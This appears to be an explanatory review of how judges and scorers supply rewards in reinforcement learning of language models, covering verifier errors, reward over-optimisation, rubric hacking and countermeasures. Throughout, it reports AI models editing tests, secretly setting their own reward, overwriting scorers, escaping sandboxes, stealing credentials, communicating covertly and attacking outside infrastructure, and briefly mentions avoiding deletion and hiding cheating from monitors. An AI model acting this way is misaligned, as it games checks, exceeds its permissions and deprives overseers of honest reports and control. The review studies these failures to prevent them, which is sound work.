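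| Model | Tasks with a checkable result | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | answer-matching program, correctness judge, tests or final database state; judges also assess some agent behaviour | preference judge, judges with rubrics or other instructions, programmatic checks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | rules and tests | generative judge with rubrics |
| GLM-5 | judges or other evaluation systems, chosen for each subject; executable tasks for agents | rules, outcome judges and generative judges |
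| Kimi K2 | known solutions and unit tests | the model's own assessments |
| INTELLECT-3 | answer-matching program backed by a correctness judge, and tests | none among the listed environments |

Z.ai combines different kinds of judges because they have different weaknesses. It found that outcome judges, which score the finished answer directly, give steadier scores than generative judges but are easier to exploit.

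Microsoft AI has the most elaborate system for open-ended tasks. Its preference judge takes several answers at once, and the company rotates their order so that each comes first once. The reward is the probability that the judge gives the first answer the top score of 5. For factual questions, another judge scores both accuracy and confidence. A confident right answer gets the largest reward, a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty, and declining to answer is neutral. A response that breaks the safety policy gets the minimum reward, however well written it is.

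INTELLECT-3 appears to have trained without preference judges, but it probably benefited from them indirectly. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on 952,000 general chat examples with reasoning generated by an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The original R1 had trained against preference judges in its final stage.

Moonshot did not disclose the training data or methods for its newer Kimi K3 at launch but promised a technical report, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The launch material therefore leaves unclear whether K3 still evaluates its own outputs.

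### When the policy judges itself

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction as Kimi K2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) described using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Combining six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. For V4, DeepSeek replaced scalar preference judges with the policy itself, acting as a generative judge. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its judgments, and DeepSeek says this requires only a minimal set of human annotations.

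This depends on models' ability to check their own work, which John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, considers a weakness of current models. In September 2026, Patel (2026) asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Schulman suggested that progress might stall where models have worse judgment or "can't check themselves well enough". He was talking about AI progress in general, but a policy that judges its own outputs will also reward the mistakes it can't recognise.

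Checking can be hard, as the Qwen Team's results show. The team had a model inspect whole software projects by running them and writing its own tests. With the best of five sets of instructions, the model picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, as measured by each project's original tests. The projects came from several models, so this wasn't strictly self-assessment, but a policy that judges its own work would face the same difficulty.

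Developers can limit the risk by keeping the judge fixed, so that training can't make it more lenient. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model, which compares every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time. Each rollout's score is the fraction of the others it beats, so one that beats five of seven earns 5/7. As training adds criteria, the newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

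A policy that writes its own criteria can cheat even more easily, by choosing ones that are trivial to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by also rewarding answers that satisfy a separate rubric the policy didn't write, so self-assessment saves work but training still depends on an outside standard.

### Necessary, convenient or absent

Developers don't need learned judges to supply rewards for generated puzzles, competitive programming, Lean proofs, or tool-use tasks with a known final state. Training runs on these tasks can grow very large without judges, as long as developers keep adding new kinds of problems.

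Learned judges are convenient for maths and science questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. A developer could keep only the questions that a program can grade well, but would lose useful material. Judges are also convenient for adjusting behaviour, because Microsoft AI can change a judge's instructions without collecting new preference data or retraining its preference judge. For a small model, copying a strong teacher model may be enough if one is available.

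A developer with no better model to copy can hardly avoid learned judges when using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve a model at creative writing, advice, research reports, proofs in ordinary prose, or large software projects with loose specifications. User feedback can help with these tasks but can't score every new attempt.

The need for judges therefore depends more on the range of tasks than on the size of the run. When Microsoft AI merged its three specialists, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the training examples but 2% of the tokens. Science, maths and coding made up 89% of the tokens because their examples contain much longer reasoning. These figures cover the fine-tuning data for the merger, not reinforcement learning compute. Still, they suggest that a developer can rely on preference judges for a third of its examples while using most of its compute on problems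 with checkable answers.

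## How scoring systems fail, and which failures judges prevent

Whether a learned judge makes scoring more reliable depends on which mistakes it removes and which it adds. A scoring system can fail in four ways, and judges help with some much more than others.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a policy must write a function for a hotel's website that takes an arrival date and a departure date and returns the number of nights. A test suite runs the function on several pairs of dates and gives a reward of 1 if every result matches the expected number.

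| Failure | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a right answer | The function returns the number 3, but the test expects the text "3 nights", which the task never mentioned | 0 |
| Accepting a wrong answer | The function miscounts stays that include 29 February, and no test covers that date | 1 |
| Measuring the wrong thing | The function counts every stay correctly but takes a minute each time, so the website can't use it | 1 |
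| Interference with the scoring | The policy edits the test file so that every test passes | 1 |

Researchers call a rejected right answer a false negative and an accepted wrong answer a false positive. In both cases the tests were meant to check whether the function counts nights correctly, but they gave the wrong result. More thorough tests or a careful judge could fix these errors.

The tests scored the slow function accurately, but they measured the wrong thing. The sodium bicarbonate rubric, which favoured the answer with the wrong dose, failed in the same way. SemiAnalysis describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead.

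Even a perfect test suite can fail if the model interferes with the scoring. SemiAnalysis reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the tests when its code failed them. In a more direct example from Anthropic, a model changed its own reward to always be 100 and didn't tell the user.

### Why most rewarded attempts can be wrong

When right attempts are rare, most of the attempts a scorer rewards can be wrong, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts are right, and the scorer accepts 95% of right attempts and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the 293 rewarded attempts are right.

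| Right attempts out of 10,000 | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

In the first row, accepting every right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to only 34%, while cutting the acceptance of wrong answers from 2% to 1% would raise it to 49%. On hard problems, then, false positives lower this share more than false negatives do.

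A policy can still learn from rewards like these if the errors are random. Each right attempt earns 0.95 on average and each wrong one earns 0.02. Any particular kind of wrong attempt is occasionally lucky, but the scorer rejects it 98% of the time, and those rejections outweigh the lucky rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates, known as Youden's index:

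J = 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93

The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Under GRPO, the average difference between the advantages of right and wrong attempts is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect scorer and a 1% success rate, this difference is 1 / 0.0995, or about 10.1. With the imperfect scorer, it is 0.93 / 0.169, or about 5.5. The scorer's errors therefore cut the training signal by almost half but don't reverse its direction.

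In theory, a policy trained with any positive J eventually becomes as accurate as one trained on perfect rewards, but real runs stop before that point. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, using either clean or randomly corrupted rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

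Smaller amounts of noise can be almost harmless. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on basic Python problems. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered its average validation reward by no more than 1 percentage point, and 30% lowered it by about 2, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

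### Errors that grow with training

Now suppose the scorer still accepts 2% of wrong attempts, but always the ones that contain a certain phrase. These attempts earn 1 every time, slightly more than the 0.95 that right attempts earn on average, and at the start there are 198 of them for every 100 right ones. Training makes the phrase more common, so the share of wrong attempts that the scorer accepts climbs from 2% towards 100%. A test of the scorer before training would have shown the same error rates as in the random case.

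In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled versions of this experiment, using arithmetic problems with exact answers and deliberately adding faults to the scorer. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. Consistent false negatives had the same effect, because the policy could learn to avoid them. For example, when the scorer rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

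Consistent false positives did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% in a run where the scorer accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and 0.6% in one where it accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate scorer. A policy can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly. In the "python" run, the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

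The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tested scorers that accepted answers close to the right one. A scorer that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided scorer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The one-sided scorer steadily pushed the policy towards guessing too high or too low.

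False positives become more common during training only if the policy finds them and can repeat them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with real test suites that passed some faulty programs. The share of false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families tested and drifted down in the third. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters exploit flawed coding tests. The models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. A stronger policy might find the same flaws unprompted, so a scorer that worked for one model may fail for its successor.

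### Recovering right answers that rules reject

The best-supported benefit of judges is fewer false negatives. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based programs with language-model judges on four sets of maths problems. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000.

More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected 22% on the hardest set and more than 40% on general science questions. They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve more problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

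Huang and colleagues then had a judge recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rules alone reached a best average score of 55.0% on six maths benchmarks. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge raised this to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. On general science, where the rules missed more correct answers, the judge added 3.6 points.

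The next step was to make the judge more accurate by training it on labelled examples. This backfired:

| Judge | Rejected right answers it recovered | Share of its acceptances that were right | During policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model | 49% | 68% | no exploitation detected |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 62% | 73% | exploited from about update 450 |
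| xVerify, 3 billion parameters, gives a verdict without reasoning | 78% | 90% | no exploitation detected |

The policy learned to output a lone opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the trained judge accepted. The judge's rewards rose sharply while true accuracy, measured with GPT-4o as the gold evaluator, fell. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

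The ordinary model was vulnerable too, and meaningless symbols fooled it about 24% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. They recommend judges like xVerify, which answer directly, because a judge that writes out its reasoning gives the policy more text to influence. The comparison between xVerify and the exploited judge gives some support for this, but the two also differed in size and training data.

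Replacing the rules with a judge is riskier than using the judge only to recheck the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 for one rule-based checker and one language-model judge. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

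How much a judge helps also depends on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong judge matters most for data that is hard to verify. The choice between rules and a judge made less difference on contest problems whose answers are mostly numbers.

### Reading the whole attempt

Tests on the final code can't show how the policy produced it. If the policy downloads the published fix for a bug, the code is correct and passes every test, but the reward reinforces searching instead of programming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool. An auditor model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and concluded that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts.

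Some training tasks have tests that don't match the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that the Qwen Team built to find these tasks before training. The judge reads the instructions, explores the software, runs commands and decides whether the tests check what the task asks for. The paper's examples of faulty tasks include tests of an unrelated feature and a test that required a typo in the output.

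The team also monitored the commands, file inspections and edits in each attempt. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so training would reinforce retrieval. The team had already secured the environment, and attempts that tampered with the evaluation software passed only 41.5% of the time. With the task-quality judge and the monitor in place, the share of tasks solved by cheating on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the monitor.

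To detect reward hacking, a monitor needs evidence from outside the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) tested whether a model could identify reward hacking in 40 attempts from the task description, transcript and result. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin flip. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate attempts. A transcript shows what the policy tried to do, but the monitor also needs the grader's code and records to tell whether that affected the reward.

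Held-out tests, which the policy hasn't seen, can catch some hacks with less compute than a judge. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found that no outright hack passed every held-out test on clearly specified problems. A developer could therefore run these tests first and use the judge only on attempts that pass. Partial solutions that rely on shortcuts could still pass the tests.

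A better scoring program can sometimes fix a badly chosen measure without any judge. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied logic puzzles in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule. The scorer checked only whether each example received the right label, so policies learned to list each example's label instead. A stricter scorer also applied the answer to a logically equivalent version of the puzzle, where only a general rule still works. Training with that scorer eliminated the shortcut.

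*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates a judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric itself. When a weak judge graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers hadn't met grew from 39% to 65% during training, according to Gupta and Joshi. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But the answers had become worse overall even though the strong judge applied the rubric faithfully, since judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts.

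### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer gives a judge a firmer basis for scoring than its own impression. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a combined reward system built at ByteDance. Specialised checkers, such as programs that run code, scored some tasks, and a generative judge scored the rest by comparing each answer with a reference. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For tasks without one, such as creative writing, a scalar preference judge picked the best of several sampled answers as the reference.

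Shen and colleagues tracked how long test scores kept improving under each kind of supervision:

| Source of the reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Specialised checkers | throughout the run |
| Generative judge with a known solution | to about step 2,800 |
| Scalar judge, or generative judge with a reference that the scalar judge chose | to about step 2,100, then declined |

This supports the combined system over a scalar judge alone, but only indirectly, because the methods scored different kinds of task and creative writing may be easier to exploit than mathematics under any judge. The last row suggests that writing out a verdict gives little protection on its own, because the generative judge lasted longer only when it had a known solution.

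The study also shows that a judge's scores can be misleading. For about 90% of the prompts in a new set of 5 million, the score was above 0.5, meaning the judge rated the policy's answer above the reference. Shen and colleagues read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones exploited the judge and were worse than the reference. They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and started training with coding and maths. In human evaluations, the larger of their two models scored 67.6, compared with 64.4 for ordinary training.

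HERO, a method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, combines two kinds of score within a single task, as Kwok and colleagues did. It uses both a 0-or-1 correctness check and a reward model's graded score.

### Keeping the policy away from the scorer

A judge can detect interference with the scoring system after it happens, but restricting what the policy can change prevents it more directly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, could overwrite the program that scored it. The model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

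Known weaknesses can be fixed without much expense or loss of performance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, securing the graders for tool-use tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. In another, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60.

Unknown weaknesses are harder to deal with. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

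### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can cause worse problems than wasted training. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a check limited to ordinary conversation could have missed it.

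A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this limits the spread, and later work found gaps in the protection. The method also leaves the flawed scoring in place.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. The misalignment was narrower than in the 2025 study, because the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the team found no evidence that it sabotaged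 research. This narrowness also made the problem hard to detect with ordinary alignment tests.

Other experiments have produced different results on how readily cheating leads to other bad behavior. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models fine-tuned on examples of low-stakes cheating also gave harmful answers, and some tried to avoid being deleted. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found essentially no misalignment beyond reward hacking in models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It attributes this to training that taught a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, without changing the model's broader character. The results may differ because of how the models learned to cheat, how much training they had or how they were tested. Even so, the worst outcomes are serious enough to justify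 preventing reward hacking before it becomes established.

### A judge is one more thing to exploit

Adding a judge can introduce false positives that grow with training. Rogero describes how OpenAI built a preference judge to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The judge happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to fine-tune new models, which spread the habit further. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that learned to answer with only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

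Using a monitor's approval as a reward carries a further risk, since it can teach the policy to conceal its cheating instead of stopping.

Developers can train judges to resist known tricks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training a judge on phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without this training. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered a single task or a few models.

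## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a judge

A judge's ordinary scoring errors can misdirect training, even if no single phrase reliably earns an undeserved high score. This happens because training that favours high-scoring answers also favours answers the judge overrates.

### Why a high score is partly luck

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with equal variance. The answers with the highest scores then tend to be both good and lucky. An answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5. In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by

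variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the variance of the error is only a quarter of the variance of quality, this fraction is 0.8, and an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4.

Random errors in a judge's scores, like those in a right-or-wrong score, hold back progress without reversing it, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality falls only if the judge's errors grow as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to reward length itself. The policy then keeps writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

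Both effects are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their experiments mainly to answers unlike those the judges were trained on. Their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warn that their results may not hold for models that can.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring true quality with human ratings would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference judge as the gold evaluator. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small judge and tracked the gold evaluator's score.

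The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the judge picks one, leaving the policy's parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning, PPO updates the policy. For both methods, the distance from the starting policy is d, the square root of the KL divergence. Picking the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.8 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 to about 10 nats.

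The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets how much the gold score gains from each unit of distance, and b sets how quickly that gain erodes. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n selection with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
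|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a / 2b, which is 5 here, and falls back to zero at d = 10. These coefficients are chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching 25 nats by selection alone would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 and the gain is 1.36.

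Larger judges had a smaller b under both methods. In best-of-n selection, a also changed smoothly with judge size. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every judge size, so the whole benefit of a larger judge came from the smaller b. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves to d = 4.48 and the gain there rises to 1.79. A larger judge therefore allows more training before the gold score starts to fall, but the score still falls eventually as long as b is above zero.

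A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The exact shape of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate judge. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. Adding a correction for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

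### The same pattern with rubrics

Rubrics replace one overall impression with explicit criteria, which might leave less room for error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this in May 2026 by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses during training. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold evaluator.

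Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted the judge's decision on a criterion as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical / science) | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
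| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the policy's score on HealthBench peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

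When the judges wrongly gave credit, the answer generally came close to meeting the criterion. Some answers covered only part of it, some left the required point unstated, and others addressed a related point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. The panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but usually preferred the original model when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

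This also weakens the good result on HealthBench, because 76% of the weight in its criteria is for including things. A policy's score can keep rising while its answers get worse in ways the criteria don't cover.

### Separating quality, bias and noise

The panel's verdicts are only an estimate of quality, and real judges have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

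score = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking here means training that raises the part of a judge's score that comes from bias while true quality stalls or falls. Nobody can observe the bias and quality parts separately in an ordinary judge's score, so the researchers planted a known bias. A main judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. An answer with the feature and a quality score of 0.4 therefore received 0.9, more than an answer with a quality score of 0.8 that lacked the feature.

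The team trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions (VerInstruct) and one for health (HealthBench), with four planted biases each. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking:

| Dataset | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio early in training | Update at which hacking began | Final benchmark score | Score without planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
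| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones before hacking began. On both datasets, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers that contained it. A bias can therefore be hardest to notice when the policy learns it fastest, because at first the feature accompanies real improvement.

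Self-praise took the longest to appear, but both policies that developed it still finished well below the untrained model, which scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on HealthBench.

Another benchmark can fail to reveal the damage if its judge has similar preferences. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

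Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. The best version compared early answers with late ones and found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 updates. Two simpler monitors that examined each update separately missed three of the six. Each run had only one planted bias, so a real judge with many small biases would be a harder test.

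### Limiting how far the policy moves

The oldest countermeasure is to limit KL divergence, either with a penalty or by stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that the two had similar effects. With a KL penalty, the policy earned a higher score from the judge at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier without improving the best result, though they caution that other training settings might change this.

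A limit on divergence can prevent the fall if it takes effect before the peak, but the developer has to know where the peak is, which depends on the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the safe divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the judge.

A developer can also locate the peak by testing saved versions of the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without a KL penalty for 1,000 updates, saved it every 100, and kept the version with the best average score on 15 benchmarks. They report results on the same benchmarks, so the selection probably inflates their scores a little.

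*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in view. The signal is the difference between the probabilities it gives those answers with and without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, and it stops shrinking when that learning ends. In all four main runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful warning.

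### Combining several judges

An ensemble scores each answer with several judges. Suppose three judges give a sound answer 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and an overrated one 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Both average 0.67. Taking the lowest score is more cautious and gives 0.6 and 0.2, so the policy gains little from an answer that fools only some of the judges.

Cautious ensembles can reduce over-optimisation even when a quarter of the comparison labels are wrong. Like Weaver's pooled judges, however, they can't correct an error that all the judges share, and they multiply the compute needed for scoring. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), cited in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

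### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout is meant to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single judge. At each update, the training program randomly removes a share of the criteria for each prompt. It scores all rollouts for that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that comparisons between them stay fair.

Suppose one rollout leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, while another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten. If the program drops half the criteria, the first rollout's lead is either 1 or 0, while the second's stays close to 0.5. The average lead is the same for both, but the reward for exploiting a single criterion becomes erratic. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

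In one study, three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, graded the models' answers to prompts from outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%.

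The table shows the average gold score over updates 400 to 600, when the decline was under way:

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout / 30% / 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

The largest gains were 3.0 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 on ResearchQA. The HealthBench-Hard gain is doubtful because a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout. The ResearchQA gain is more convincing because dropout helped at every size and both rates. Most settings had only one run.

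Dropout barely changed the peak gold score, but on ResearchQA it reduced the decline that followed. By update 600, the 8-billion-parameter model's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The advantage persisted when the team extended training to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse. On HealthBench-Hard, removing 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than using no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

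Dropping criteria at random works less well when several of them test the same thing. With three such criteria, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that groups similar criteria and drops them together did better in all six main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain depends on which runs are compared, because ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs in that setting.

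### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. RubricArmor, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for missing or vague criteria before training starts:

1. One model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
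3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are intact.

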